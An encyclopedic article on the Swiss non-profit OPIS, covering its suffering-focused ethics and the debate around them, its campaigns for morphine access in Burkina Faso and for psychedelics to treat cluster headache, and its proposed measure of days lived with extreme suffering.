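# The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS): its ethics, its campaigns and its work on AI

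## What OPIS is and why it puts intense suffering first

The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) is a Swiss non-profit association based in Geneva. Jonathan Leighton, a writer on ethics who trained as a biochemist, founded it in 2016 and is its executive director. OPIS argues that preventing intense suffering, in humans and all other sentient beings, should be society's highest ethical priority. Intense suffering here means suffering so severe that relieving it takes precedence over other goals. Extreme suffering is its worst form. The sufferer finds it unbearable and may prefer death.

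OPIS calls itself a "think-and-do tank", and its campaigns so far have mostly been about access to medicines. It has campaigned for dying cancer patients in poorer countries to have morphine, and for people with cluster headache to have legal access to psychedelics. Cluster headache causes recurrent attacks of extreme pain on one side of the head, usually around one eye, that last 15 minutes to 3 hours. OPIS now puts more of its effort into persuading governments to make the prevention of suffering part of their decisions, and it has begun to urge people who work on AI safety to consider it too.

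### Purpose, money and founder

OPIS's statutes define its purpose as promoting the prevention of intense suffering worldwide "as our overriding ethical priority", through research, educational tools and campaigns. They also commit it to helping as many individuals as its resources allow, and to treating equally intense suffering as equally important regardless of species. The statutes' purpose clauses appear in *World Governance Approaches to Suffering* (2024).

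OPIS is tax-exempt in Switzerland as a public-benefit organisation and relies on private donations (Leighton, 2020). Leighton's crowdfunding appeal, *Help OPIS Prevent Intense Suffering*, listed a fundraising team of three. American donors can give through OPIS's *Compassionate Governance* page on the donation site Every.org, hosted by the charity Ashgro. Ashgro houses AI safety projects within its own legal structure and keeps their accounts, which gives them access to grants they might otherwise miss. It is a slightly surprising host for OPIS, whose record is in palliative care and headache. OPIS's public description names nineteen organisations it has worked with, from the World Health Organization to the patient group Clusterbusters, but gives no budget or headcount. The scale of the fundraising suggests a very small operation built around one person.

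Leighton came to ethics late. He took a doctorate at Basel in 1995, then worked in marketing for the fragrance industry and as a communications consultant, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*. His first book, *The Battle for Compassion* (2011), draws on physics, biology, psychology and philosophy to address the question "What matters?" *‘The Battle for Compassion’*, a notice of the book on a discussion forum, describes its position as "negative utilitarianism plus". Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering; the "plus" reflects that Leighton still valued existence. One reader objected that a theory with any positive values is not negative utilitarianism.

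Leighton worked on that difficulty for another decade. In *New book*, a post announcing *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton (2023) still describes the result as "a form of negative utilitarianism", now labelled xNU+. The title's tango is between the human being who wants a meaningful life and the detached, rational agent who wants unbearable suffering not to happen. Leighton thinks each is right about something, and that most ethical theories go wrong by always giving the same one priority.

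### From urgency to priority

Leighton tries to build an ethics without the word "ought". In Sentientism's podcast interview *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, he says he would rather describe experiences and ask what is true of them. He finds that they differ in urgency. A person in agony needs it to stop, and that need is part of agony itself, whereas a contented person has no matching need for more contentment. Karl Popper drew the same contrast in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where he wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" and that there is no similar call to make a happy man happier.

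Leighton argues that one person's agony should be urgent for others too. He holds that the separate self persisting through time is an illusion, so nobody has rational grounds for caring about one stream of experience and ignoring the rest. OPIS concedes on its ethics page that this argument seldom moves people in practice, and that motivating them depends mostly on empathy.

Leighton extends the argument to beings who do not exist yet by asking his listeners to picture a barren, rocky planet in a distant solar system. People may want to fill it with life, but they could put this off for a million years, or forever, without harming anyone, because nobody is there to miss anything. A person screaming in pain cannot wait. Leighton says that creating happiness is permissible but on a different level from relieving suffering. He does not quite say that a happy planet would be no better than an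 empty one, and the example does not show this.

The third step, which concerns the most extreme suffering, turns a difference in urgency into a strict priority. Some suffering is bad enough to make non-existence preferable, and people in that state do try to end their lives. Leighton has cited a patient he supported who had SUNCT, an extremely painful neurological disorder, and who at one point attempted suicide. He adds that anyone who has not been through something comparable will probably underestimate how bad such suffering is. The "x" in xNU+ stands for "extreme" or "intense", and OPIS expressly excludes milder pains such as pinpricks and the occasional headache.

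From these steps Leighton concludes that happiness in one place cannot cancel extreme suffering in another. The "U" therefore keeps only part of utilitarianism. He wants to have as much impact as possible and to help more individuals rather than fewer, but he refuses to combine suffering and happiness into a single total. His view of personal identity only partly supports this conclusion. If each moment of experience is in effect its own subject, then a moment of agony gains nothing from anyone's later bliss. But if all of us are at bottom one subject, as he also suggests, then trading one being's pain for another's joy resembles the trade a single person makes by going to the dentist. Leighton treats these as two ways of looking at the same issue, but they support opposite answers to whether bliss can compensate for agony.

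### Animals

The argument applies regardless of species. If suffering matters because of what it is like, then equal suffering matters equally in a pig and in a person, and the scale of a moral problem depends on how much suffering it involves. This is why OPIS calls factory farming, "in terms of scale, the greatest moral catastrophe of our times". It also says that animal suffering is the area with the greatest potential for reducing harm, and often the one where a given amount of money achieves the most. In *The Ethics of Impact*, Leighton had already argued that philanthropy to end the torture of animals belongs alongside philanthropy to relieve human misery.

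He extends the point to wild animals, which most animal advocates don't address. In the Sentientism interview he mentions vaccination, contraception and rescue from natural disasters. He also raises the possibility of engineering animals to feel less pain, which he expects people to find "very controversial". He worries about human hubris in nature, but thinks it would be uncompassionate to refuse to use an effective way to reduce their suffering if one existed.

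OPIS has not followed its own arithmetic in choosing its work. Leighton says that it has pursued the end of factory farming "to a lesser extent", through posts and talks, while most of its campaigning has been for human patients. Its 2020 plans included fighting "ag-gag" laws, which prohibit undercover investigation of farms, and OPIS (2024) promised donors a stronger focus on animals. OPIS argues that a pragmatic approach must also deal with human suffering. That may well be sound strategy, since people whose own pain goes untreated are unlikely to respond to appeals about chickens, but this judgement about persuasion does not follow from the principle of equal suffering.

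### What the "plus" adds

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines the strict theory as holding that an act is right if and only if it leaves no more total negative well-being than any other act open to the agent. Leighton departs from this in several ways. He gives priority only to intense suffering, whereas the strict theory counts all suffering, however slight. He also speaks of better and worse directions for action instead of calling acts right or wrong.

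The largest departure is the "+". Leighton accepts that people want to thrive and want sentient life to continue, and he says any realistic ethics must make room for such a strong intuition. He gives similar standing to the intuition against harming some people to benefit others, even when the benefits outweigh the harm. He is less clear about what kind of standing he means. OPIS writes that a workable framework has to leave room for people to flourish, and for some of their moral intuitions, if they are to be effective agents of change. Read literally, that makes flourishing a condition for preventing suffering effectively. Elsewhere Leighton gives the wish to exist equal standing with the prevention of suffering, which leads to different conclusions when the two conflict.

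### Can enough happiness outweigh agony?

Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering on one scale, so they think enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. Leighton's counterexample is the murder of a child in front of its parents, which he thinks no number of blissful beings could justify. Most people find this intuitively compelling. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the intuition is unreliable, and in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) he offers an argument that does not depend on it.

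Ord's target is what he calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism: happiness counts, but some amount of suffering exists that no happiness can outweigh. Of the types he lists, this is the closest to xNU+. Line up the intensities of pain from extreme agony (level 0) down to a pinprick (level n), so that each differs from the next by a barely detectable amount. Let B(i) be the badness of a million people suffering at level i. Suppose no step hides an infinite jump, so that at each one B(i) ≤ k(i) × B(i+1) for some finite number k(i). Multiplying along the line gives

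B(0) ≤ k(0) × k(1) × … × k(n−1) × B(n).

So a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks. By the same reasoning about the number of people, a million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one, which a happy year can surely outweigh. Ord then argues that, unless the value of happiness has an upper limit, enough happiness can be worth any finite multiple of that happy year, so some amount of happiness outweighs the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the threshold must accept a jump somewhere, in the intensity of pain, the number of sufferers or the value of happiness.

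Leighton accepts a jump in intensity. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, posting as jonleighton, he agrees that suffering so extreme that a person would give up life to escape it is qualitatively distinct. The sufferer marks the threshold by no longer being able to bear the pain. This is a better answer than picking a number on a scale, but it doesn't solve the problem. Ord's line still contains two adjacent pains, one just bearable and one just not, and only the second gets absolute priority. When there is suffering on both sides, it is unclear whether a minute of the second should come before years of the first. Leighton falls back on the view that ethics often cannot reach a definite answer without intuitions or arbitrary decisions. That is honest, but it weakens his complaint that classical utilitarians use numbers in ways they cannot justify.

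Ord's argument still allows a very large multiplier. If the line had a hundred steps and each pain were at most twice as bad as the next, the multiplier could be as large as 2^100, or about 10^30. A classical utilitarian could accept that figure and agree with Leighton about nearly every choice a government or charity will face, but they would disagree about futures with astronomical numbers of happy beings.

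Ord's second argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that people often choose to suffer for the sake of happiness. They train for races, and they sprint for the bus to get to the theatre. If everybody would gladly accept five units of suffering for ten of happiness, a theory that forbids the trade makes everyone worse off by their own judgement. This objection applies to a threshold view only when the suffering is above the threshold, but people do risk terrible pain for the sake of a full life. Leighton replies that choosing to suffer is fundamentally different from imposing suffering on someone else. He also doubts that many people who had been through cluster headaches would choose them again, whatever else their lives offered. He and Ord disagree about whether a person's judgement in the middle of an attack or on a good day should have authority, and Leighton sides with the judgement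 made during the attack. His case is strongest for those who never had a choice, including all farmed animals.

### Would it be better to end all life?

If only suffering counts, then painlessly killing every sentient being would be right, because it would leave no suffering. R. N. Smart published this objection in English in 1958. Ingemar Hedenius had made it in Swedish three years earlier, against his own theory. Ord adds everyday examples. He argues that anyone who thinks the average life contains more bad than good must regard a mother's sudden death as good for her, and must admire the healthcare system that saves the fewest lives.

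Asked in the Sentientism interview about antinatalism, the view that bringing new beings into existence is wrong, Leighton says it is "an entirely valid perspective" that nobody would willingly have created this world from scratch. But he says we are already in it, and the question is what we can reasonably do now. He denies "any kind of obligation to take destructive steps". In his post on *The Tango of Ethics*, he also says that a future is reasonable to preserve only if it reflects the principle of preventing extreme suffering.

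The strength of this reply depends on what the "+" means. If human intuitions count only because ignoring them would make people worse at reducing suffering, then the reply is practical, and it no longer applies in the imaginary case where the button works and nobody is left to object. If the wish for life to continue counts in its own right, then it can outweigh an enormous amount of future agony, and extreme suffering is no longer the overriding priority that the OPIS statutes make it. Leighton postpones that choice by talking about two levels. This may not be a problem for an organisation that lobbies health ministries, but it does not answer the philosophical objection.

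Knutsson gives a different and better answer. He says that the people who press this objection are usually traditional utilitarians, whose own theory implies that killing everyone would be right in cases at least as disturbing. If someone could kill all of humanity and replace them with machines or genetically modified beings with slightly more total well-being, traditional utilitarianism implies that they should, even if the world is already a paradise without suffering. It can also imply this when the replacement would increase suffering, provided that happiness increases by more, whereas a negative utilitarian would refuse. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that objections to it have little force in comparing the two theories when traditional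 utilitarianism faces similar ones. He has looked for new counterexamples instead.

Knutsson's argument works against rival theories that also judge killing by totals. Someone who thinks killing violates rights, whatever the totals, can reject both theories, and Leighton draws on that view when he allows for the intuition against causing harm.

OPIS can justify its daily work without winning this dispute. Ord himself says it is perfectly reasonable to hold that relieving suffering is often a more effective use of effort than promoting happiness, and that almost all classical utilitarians would agree. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, endorsing *The Tango of Ethics*, wrote that nearly everyone should give "much greater weight to the prevention of severe suffering". Greater weight is enough to justify morphine for the dying. The stricter claim starts to matter when OPIS considers which long-term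 futures are worth having.

### A campaigning group in a research movement

Leighton's natural audience has been the effective altruism (EA) movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. From 2014 to 2016 he sat on the advisory council of GBS Switzerland, a think tank that later became the Effective Altruism Foundation. He has called OPIS "EA-associated" on the movement's forum, and he helped to organise a workshop in the Swiss Alps for members who put suffering first. The movement also influenced Leighton, who became vegan after some effective altruists asked him about veganism.

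Within EA, he is among the minority who hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding trace such views back to Buddhist thinkers, including the eighth-century philosopher Shantideva. xNU+ is probably closest to the principle Vinding defends in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, that the interest in avoiding extreme suffering comes before every other interest. Outside EA, OPIS is an ally of the Algosphere Alliance, a network devoted to alleviating suffering, which had 57 people and nine organisations in December 2023.

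Vinding co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which mainly produces books and essays. Its yearly budget had been around $125,000, and it said in a fundraising post that it expected to need at least $200,000 for the following year, so even the research side of this field is tiny. Much of that research concerns s-risks, which are risks of far more suffering than all that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* makes grants for research on the same subject. OPIS shares the worry, but it lobbies officials, works with patient groups and tries to change what governments treat as urgent.

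Some disagreement lies behind this division of labour. Leighton has complained that people in EA readily see why astronomical suffering must not happen but find smaller amounts of extreme suffering easier to accept, although each victim's experience is just as bad. An s-risk researcher could answer that the number of victims matters, as OPIS accepts in its statutes. Leighton's best response is that learning to relieve agony now makes a society less likely to entrench callous values later, though nobody has tested this hypothesis.

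He also argues that EA neglects the direct relief of human pain today, partly because the obstacles are often legal or regulatory, which makes success uncertain and hard to demonstrate. Comparing an hour of agony relieved with a life saved requires putting both on a common scale, and he thinks the usual ways of doing so rest on questionable assumptions. For this reason, he has proposed a separate measure, Days Lived with Extreme Suffering. Relieving human pain also compares poorly with work on animals, where the same money may prevent more suffering.

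Only some of this amounts to a charge of bias. A donor who hesitates to fund a campaign because nobody can tell whether it will work is being careful, and the preference for animals follows from OPIS's own premises. The point about comparison is stronger, because a method that cannot account for agony will rank relieving it low, however little that costs. In 2018 Leighton made the case to effective altruists in their own terms, in a paper presenting access to morphine as a potentially cost-effective cause.

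## Campaigns for access to morphine and to psychedelics for cluster headache

Morphine relieves severe pain, costs little and is on the World Health Organization's (WHO) model list of essential medicines, but most people who need it can't get it. *Left behind in pain* (2023), the palliative care charity Cairdeas' summary of a WHO report, states that high-income countries received more than 95% of the world's opioids and low-income countries received 0.03%. Half of the lower-income countries in WHO's survey said that at least 80% of their patients could not get morphine when they needed it.

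The price of the drug explains little of this. *Perceptions of Barriers to Using Opioid Analgesics* (Aregay, O'Connor and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual obstacles in African countries: overly strict drug laws, no budget for imports, poor training, rules that let only doctors prescribe, and prescribers who fear making a mistake. A health ministry can remove one of these obstacles and still be held back by another. In Eswatini, Ethiopia and Tanzania, even doctors need special authorisation, according to *Comprehensive scoping review of palliative care development in Africa* (Bastos, Garralda and colleagues, 2024). Packaging can also be an obstacle. Madagascar's hospitals receive morphine syrup in one-litre containers and have no proper facilities for dividing it up, according to the African Palliative Care Association's atlas of the continent (APCA, 2026).

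Uganda and Rwanda have done much better than most African countries. Both produce oral morphine, let nurses prescribe it and give it to patients free, and both estimate that more than 70% of their health facilities have it. In at least 48 of Africa's 54 countries, fewer than 30% of primary care facilities do. But a clinic can stock morphine while most patients nearby go without, and Aregay and colleagues cite an estimate that oral morphine was accessible to only 2.3% of Ugandans in need.

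OPIS took up the issue as a matter of human rights. On 14 March 2018 it co-organised a panel in Geneva during a session of the UN Human Rights Council. In its notice for the event, *Ending the agony* (2018), OPIS blamed "disproportionate concerns about misuse" and a neglect of suffering within medicine. Leighton (2018) wrote a guide of the same title for the session, with comments from four other contributors. The panel made OPIS visible to people who were trying to change their countries' laws, and Hospice Burkina, the palliative care association of Burkina Faso, got in touch.

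### What came of the work in Burkina Faso

Martin Lankoandé, an anaesthesiologist who had trained in palliative care at Hospice Africa Uganda, founded Hospice Burkina in 2017. He wanted a national conference at which officials and doctors would agree on reforms, but the health ministry declined to fund it. OPIS then raised €10,000 online, as Lankoandé, Ouédroago and colleagues (2021) recount in *Palliative Care Development in Burkina Faso*. OPIS also helped write the case to the government and drafted a strategy for access to morphine.

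About 100 people attended the conference in Ouagadougou on 2 and 3 December 2019. The day before, a few of the organisers had visited two cancer patients at home. One of them, Mamadou, was in agony and died a week later. The health minister, Léonie Claudine Lougué, promised to carry out the conference's recommendations to develop palliative care policies, train staff and provide liquid morphine. Lankoandé already knew her from earlier work. Leighton, Lankoandé and Merriman call this a "fortunate circumstance" in *The Initiative to launch Palliative Care in Burkina Faso*.

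Hospice Burkina reported that by August 2021 the ministry had ordered 5 kg of morphine powder for making syrup, the National Assembly was considering a bill on the right to palliative care, and two teaching institutions were preparing courses. It also reported that the country had no national strategy for palliative care and nobody in the ministry responsible for it, that ministers changed so often that advocates had to keep starting again, and that COVID-19 had delayed everything.

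Later evidence from outside the partnership is mixed. APCA counts six specialised palliative care services in Burkina Faso in 2025, up from none in 2017. That is 0.03 per 100,000 people, the African median. But the atlas does not list Burkina Faso among the countries that have a stand-alone palliative care strategy, are preparing one, cover palliative care in their health laws, or have a responsible authority in the health ministry. Nor is it among the six countries where at least 30% of urban primary care facilities have oral morphine.

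Eric Some, who ran a separate palliative care project in the country, had much the same experience. He had trained 33 people by November 2024, more than twice his target, but couldn't get a meeting with the minister at the time, according to Ramsey's *It's a Start!*. Public hospitals had morphine but could not or would not share it, and Eric Some concluded that palliative care would have to begin in the private sector. Ramsey describes Some's group as the country's only palliative care provider, which is hard to reconcile with the six services in the atlas, so even the encouraging number should be treated with some caution.

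It is also hard to say how much of the growth OPIS caused, because the number of services in French-speaking Africa tripled over the same period. Neighbouring Benin went from two services to eleven, wrote palliative care into law, and is the only African country that has both updated its strategy within the past five years and put it into operation with an audit. The €10,000 OPIS spent on a conference that the ministry would not fund may well have been good value. But OPIS's *Burkina Faso takes major step forward on palliative care and pain relief* presented the minister's promise as the most important result, and most of what she promised has not happened.

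### Cluster headache and its standard treatments

OPIS's other medical campaign is for access to psychedelics for cluster headache, a condition that affects about 0.1% of people at some point in their lives. The benefit of these drugs is much less certain than that of morphine, which nobody seriously doubts.

About 85% of people with cluster headache have the episodic form, in which bouts of attacks last one to three months and come once or twice a year, with long gaps between them. The others have chronic cluster headache, which can go on for years with little or no break. Some patients have eight to ten attacks a day, and attacks often wake them at night. People bang their heads against walls to distract themselves from the pain.

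Patients need treatments both to stop attacks that have begun and to prevent new ones. Injected sumatriptan usually stops an attack quickly, but its possible effects on the heart and blood vessels limit how often a patient can use it, so someone with eight attacks a day can't treat them all with it. High-flow oxygen is safe, but it can take 10 to 15 minutes to work, doesn't help everyone and requires the equipment to be at hand. For prevention, verapamil is moderately effective but also carries cardiovascular risks. Prednisone often works better, but its side effects usually limit its use to about two weeks, and attacks typically return afterwards. A newer antibody drug, Emgality, makes attacks less frequent in many patients. This account comes from OPIS. *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation* (Czopek, Jończyk and colleagues, 2025), an independent review, also finds that standard treatments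 often bring incomplete relief or side effects.

Only 47% of people with cluster headache in the EU had unrestricted access to standard treatments in 2019, according to ClusterFree, an advocacy group that works with OPIS. Wider access to oxygen would help many of the others without new evidence or changes to drug law, but OPIS's stated goals for cluster headache focus on psychedelics.

### Patients' reports

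Patients discovered the possible effect themselves and described it in support groups and on internet forums. Sewell and colleagues (2006), in *Response of cluster headache to psilocybin and LSD*, interviewed 53 people who had tried psilocybin (the psychoactive compound in "magic mushrooms"), LSD or both for their headaches. Of 26 people who had used psilocybin during attacks, 22 said it stopped them. Twenty-five of 48 psilocybin users and seven of eight LSD users said the drug ended a whole cluster period.

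Everyone in that sample had already used the drugs, and the researchers found them through support groups and surveys. A patient who tried psilocybin once, felt no better and left the group would probably not have been included. It is also hard to tell whether the drugs caused a recovery, because an attack can end by itself after 15 minutes and an episodic cluster usually ends within three months even without treatment. If people turn to psychedelics when a cluster is at its worst, many will improve soon afterwards anyway. This is a bigger problem for the claim that psychedelics end cluster periods than for the claim that they stop attacks, since patients who have had hundreds of attacks know how long theirs usually last.

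Larger surveys have the same weakness to different degrees. In one survey of 496 people, which Czopek and colleagues summarise, more than 70% of those who had used psilocybin or LSD reported at least moderate protection against attacks. A Dutch survey of 643 patients covered drug use in general, so it did not depend on finding people who had tried psychedelics. Among those who had, 56–60% reported fewer attacks, but respondents were again judging from memory and knew what they had taken.

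The most dramatic reports concern DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic that some patients inhale. OPIS quotes interim results from an international survey in which 85 people had used it to stop attacks. Two-thirds said it removed the pain completely, about four in five said it worked every time or almost every time, and over half said it took less than 30 seconds. Attacks ending naturally can't easily explain relief this fast and consistent. But people who got no relief from DMT had less reason to answer the survey, and Czopek and colleagues found no registered trial of the drug for headache.

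In *Removing the legal barriers to treating the excruciating pain of cluster headaches*, Leighton argues that there are so many reports of the drugs working that it is "vanishingly improbable" that chance or artefact could explain them. He is right about chance, but the number of reports doesn't rule out artefact, because a thousand reports from people who stayed in a group after a drug worked for them share the same bias as ten. The reports also aren't fully independent, since many of these patients read the same forums and learned there what to expect.

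### Clinical evidence

In 2025 OPIS helped to produce clinical data. *Clinical treatment of cluster headache with the serotonergic indoleamine psychedelics* (Leighton et al., 2025) describes nine patients for whom conventional treatment had failed. A pain clinic in Zurich treated them with psilocybin or LSD under Switzerland's compassionate use rules, which let doctors give patients drugs that lack general approval. Eight patients responded, several with long periods free of attacks.

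A clinic can follow its patients more closely than a survey can, and these were hard cases. But the series had no comparison group, and most of the patients also received ketamine separately, so it is harder to tell what caused a long remission. Whether a patient has "responded" is partly a matter of judgement, and the lead author had campaigned for this treatment for years. The paper's conclusion supports lowering the legal barriers to these drugs. None of this implies bad faith, but people with no stake in the result should try to repeat it.

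The only randomised, placebo-controlled trial of psilocybin for cluster headache with published results appeared in 2022. As Czopek and colleagues describe its design, researchers assigned 16 people to psilocybin or placebo, in three low doses five days apart, and 14 completed the study. Participants kept headache diaries from two weeks before treatment to eight weeks after. Attacks fell by about 30% in the three weeks after psilocybin treatment began, mostly in people with chronic cluster headache, but the result was not statistically significant. The remaining attacks did not become significantly shorter or milder. The trial was too small to show whether psilocybin works, because one participant whose cluster happened to end in those weeks could shift the average considerably.

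Ten participants returned at least six months later for a second course. *Psilocybin pulse regimen reduces cluster headache attack frequency* (2024) reports that their attacks fell from an average of 18.4 a week to 9.8, a drop of about 47% (p = 0.013). Advocates cite this figure, and it is encouraging, especially as people improved whether or not the first course had helped them. However, it compares the ten with their own condition just before treatment, not with a placebo group. The p-value means that a fall this large would be unlikely if nothing had changed, but the change could have come from a cluster running its course rather than from psilocybin. People who disliked the first course may also have chosen not to return.

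Blinding is also difficult, because participants can often tell a psychedelic from a placebo, and those who expect relief may record fewer attacks. Czopek and colleagues list this among the general weaknesses of psychedelic trials. The low doses in the 2022 trial may have made the drug harder to recognise. The fall in attacks also did not depend on how strongly people felt the drug, which is some evidence that expectation was not the whole explanation.

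The evidence as a whole justifies larger trials, and compassionate use for patients whom standard treatments have failed. It does not show that psychedelics are better than those treatments, because no trial has compared the two. Larger trials have been slow to come. In 2025 two trials of LSD were recruiting, and a second psilocybin trial had stopped early.

### Safety, and how much proof to ask for

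Czopek and colleagues warn of cardiovascular risks and psychological distress. Psychedelics also activate a serotonin receptor linked to heart valve disease, particularly with chronic use, and a cluster headache patient might need treatment on and off for decades. Researchers have so far reported only passing problems in trials, such as nausea, fatigue and anxiety, but the trials provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of ten patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) at the 95% confidence level.

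Leighton replies that evaluations rank psilocybin and LSD among the least harmful recreational drugs, far below alcohol, and that patients often need only a few doses, sometimes too small to cause hallucinations. Standard treatments have cardiovascular risks too. Prohibition also endangers patients by leaving them with substances of uncertain purity, little reliable information and the fear of prosecution.

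For someone who has run out of options and is thinking of suicide, this is a good reply. But Leighton goes further and says access would be essential "even if there were doubts about their efficacy". Whether that is true depends on how serious the doubts are. Desperate patients have good reason to accept a risk for a reasonable chance of relief, but they are also the easiest to harm with treatments that don't work.

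### The campaign and its allies

OPIS joined this cause late. Clusterbusters, a patient-led group based in the United States, has worked on it for about 25 years, and patients and academic researchers built up most of the evidence. OPIS added an ethical argument and contacts among philosophers and drug policy reformers.

OPIS's main contribution was a policy paper by Leighton, *Legalising access to psilocybin to end the agony of cluster headaches*, published in November 2020. In it, Leighton asks governments to let doctors prescribe psilocybin and related drugs for cluster headache, and to stop prosecuting patients who possess small amounts to treat themselves. He also presents general decriminalisation as an option. Several neurologists signed the paper, as did the philosophers Peter Singer, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp and the drug researcher David Nutt. OPIS sent it to politicians and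 neurological associations, along with a two-minute animated film about the pain. OPIS does not claim that the paper changed any law.

The clearest practical result came from OPIS's joint work with TheraPsil, a non-profit that helps patients in Canada get legal access to psilocybin. On 7 June 2024, Health Canada authorised the drug for one person with cluster headache through its Special Access Program, but the decision did not change the law for others. OPIS calls Canada and Switzerland two of the few countries that have explicitly allowed such patients to use psychedelics outside trials.

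In November 2025 a new group, ClusterFree, took on much of the public campaigning. The Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, incubated the group, and Alfredo Parra leads it. Leighton and Bob Wold, the director of Clusterbusters, are advisers. ClusterFree began with a global open letter and eleven letters to particular countries. So far it has mostly gathered signatures and contacts, though it says a US state legislator now supports it.

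Singer also signed the global letter, and on 11 December 2025 he published a column that mentioned OPIS and the Zurich case series. The column brought the cause to a much wider audience, but it was not a new, independent endorsement, because Singer had backed the campaign since 2020. Its title, *The Best Treatment for the Most Painful Medical Condition Is Illegal*, also overstates the trial evidence. The campaign relies on a small group of people with overlapping roles. For example, Andrés Gómez Emilsson, ClusterFree's co-founder and the president of the Qualia Research Institute, also sits on OPIS's advisory board.

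OPIS's latest step was a submission in November 2026 to an expert panel set up by the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the main UN body for drug policy. The panel had invited stakeholders to contribute, so taking part is not in itself a sign of influence. OPIS made four recommendations:

- endorse compassionate medical access to controlled substances;
- make inadequately relieved suffering central to deciding who is eligible;
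- promote clear national legal mechanisms and timely authorisation;
- enable patients to take the drugs at home where this is medically appropriate.

The first three would matter for many conditions besides cluster headache, and they don't depend on psychedelics outperforming approved drugs. Home use is harder to defend on present evidence. The published trials tested courses of psilocybin for preventing attacks, whereas the case for using psychedelics to stop an attack at home rests on patients' own reports. But an attack may end before a patient can reach a clinic, so allowing treatment only under supervision would rule out this use.

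## Measuring extreme suffering

Health economists usually count ill health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, whether to early death or to time spent in poor health. For poor health the calculation is

DALYs = number of people × share of the year spent in the condition × disability weight,

where the weight runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). About 1.16 billion people have migraine, they spend about 8.5% of the year in attacks, and the weight is 0.44, which gives roughly 43 million DALYs a year. Cluster headache has no official weight. About 3 million adults have it in a given year and are in pain for an average of 2.4% of the time, so even at the maximum weight of 1 it would come to only 72,000 DALYs. To match migraine it would need a weight of about 600. The inputs come from the Qualia Research Institute's *Quantifying the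 Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* (2024), a study led by Alfredo Parra, who now runs ClusterFree.

Part of that gap is justified, since migraine affects hundreds of times more people. But each condition has a single weight, so a mild attack counts the same as the worst one, and because weights are capped at 1, an hour of agony can never count for more than an hour of being dead. Some people evidently consider the agony worse, since they would rather die than endure it. Parra (2025), in *How much should we value averting a Day Lived in Extreme Suffering*, asks readers to imagine an hour of invasive surgery without anaesthesia, with no risk of death and no pain afterwards. Most people would do almost anything to avoid it, but even at the maximum weight it counts as 1/8,760 of a DALY.

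In the 2010 weights, the terminal phase of cancer, kidney disease or liver disease scored 0.519 without medication and 0.508 with it. On those figures, medicating a dying patient for a month is worth about eight hours of healthy life. Raising the cap wouldn't change these scores, because both are far below 1. The weights come largely from members of the public comparing short descriptions of health states, and Salomon and colleagues (2015), who revised them, found that they are sensitive to details of the wording. Leighton, posting as jonleighton, objects that asking people to judge a condition they don't have "just doesn't work for extreme suffering".

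### Days and years above a threshold

In 2017 a Lancet commission on palliative care proposed a suffering-adjusted life year, modelled on the DALY. Leighton dropped the years lost to death because they contain no suffering, which left Years Lived with Suffering (YLS). In *The Tango of Ethics* he added two narrower measures. Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS) counts time at "approximately 7/10 and above" on a scale from 0 to 10, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES) counts time at approximately 9/10 and above. He chose days for DLES because even a short time at that level matters.

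Neither measure uses weights. A population's DLES is the total number of hours its members spend at 9 or above, divided by 24. Every hour of extreme suffering also counts as severe, so adding the two totals together would count it twice.

Suppose a patient has three one-hour attacks a day for 60 days, for a total of 180 hours, or 7.5 days, of pain. If half the attacks peak at 9 or above and each stays at its peak for 42 minutes, only those 90 peaks count. They add up to 63 hours, or about 2.6 DLES. If the same patient rated every peak at 8, the total would be zero.

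### Three million days, or five

Parra's 2024 study was the first to apply DLES to a disease. It multiplies the number of people with cluster headache by how often they have attacks, how long the attacks last, and the share of that time they spend at each level of pain. Parra took a prevalence of 53 per 100,000 adults from a meta-analysis, assumed that 20% of patients have the chronic form and that 43% have access to treatment, and simulated 3,036 patients. Chronic patients without treatment spent an average of 596 hours a year in pain, compared with 99 hours for episodic patients with treatment. Scaled up to the world, the results give 74,200 person-years in pain, of which 13,600 were at 9 or above, equal to nearly 5 million DLES.

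The inputs on prevalence and frequency are reasonably good, but those on intensity are poor, and a measure with a cut-off at 9 depends heavily on them. For intensity, the model draws on three small studies in which patients recorded their attacks in diaries. In one, 42 patients each rated a single untreated attack, and 69% gave it at least 9. In another, 57 patients recorded 500 attacks. The median rating for the untreated ones was 7.0, and three-quarters were rated 8.4 or below, though these patients may have left their milder attacks untreated. The third study used a five-point scale, which Parra had to convert.

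In 2025, Parra (under his full surname, Parra-Hinojosa) and colleagues published a revised estimate in *The heavy tail of extreme pain exacerbates health inequality*, a paper in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. It put the total at about 3.1 million DLES, or roughly one day per patient per year, down by more than a third. Parra attributes most of the drop to a new assumption about the ratio of severe to milder attacks. YLSS fell by only about a fifth, from 46,200 to 36,000. Low and high values for the main inputs give a range of 700,000 to 11 million DLES, so the estimate is best read as "probably somewhere in the low millions". The paper is not an outside check on OPIS's case, since Leighton gave feedback on the 2024 study and advises Parra's organisation.

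### Heavy tails

The "heavy tail" in the paper's title means that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. This could be true of patients or of pain itself, and the evidence for the two is very different.

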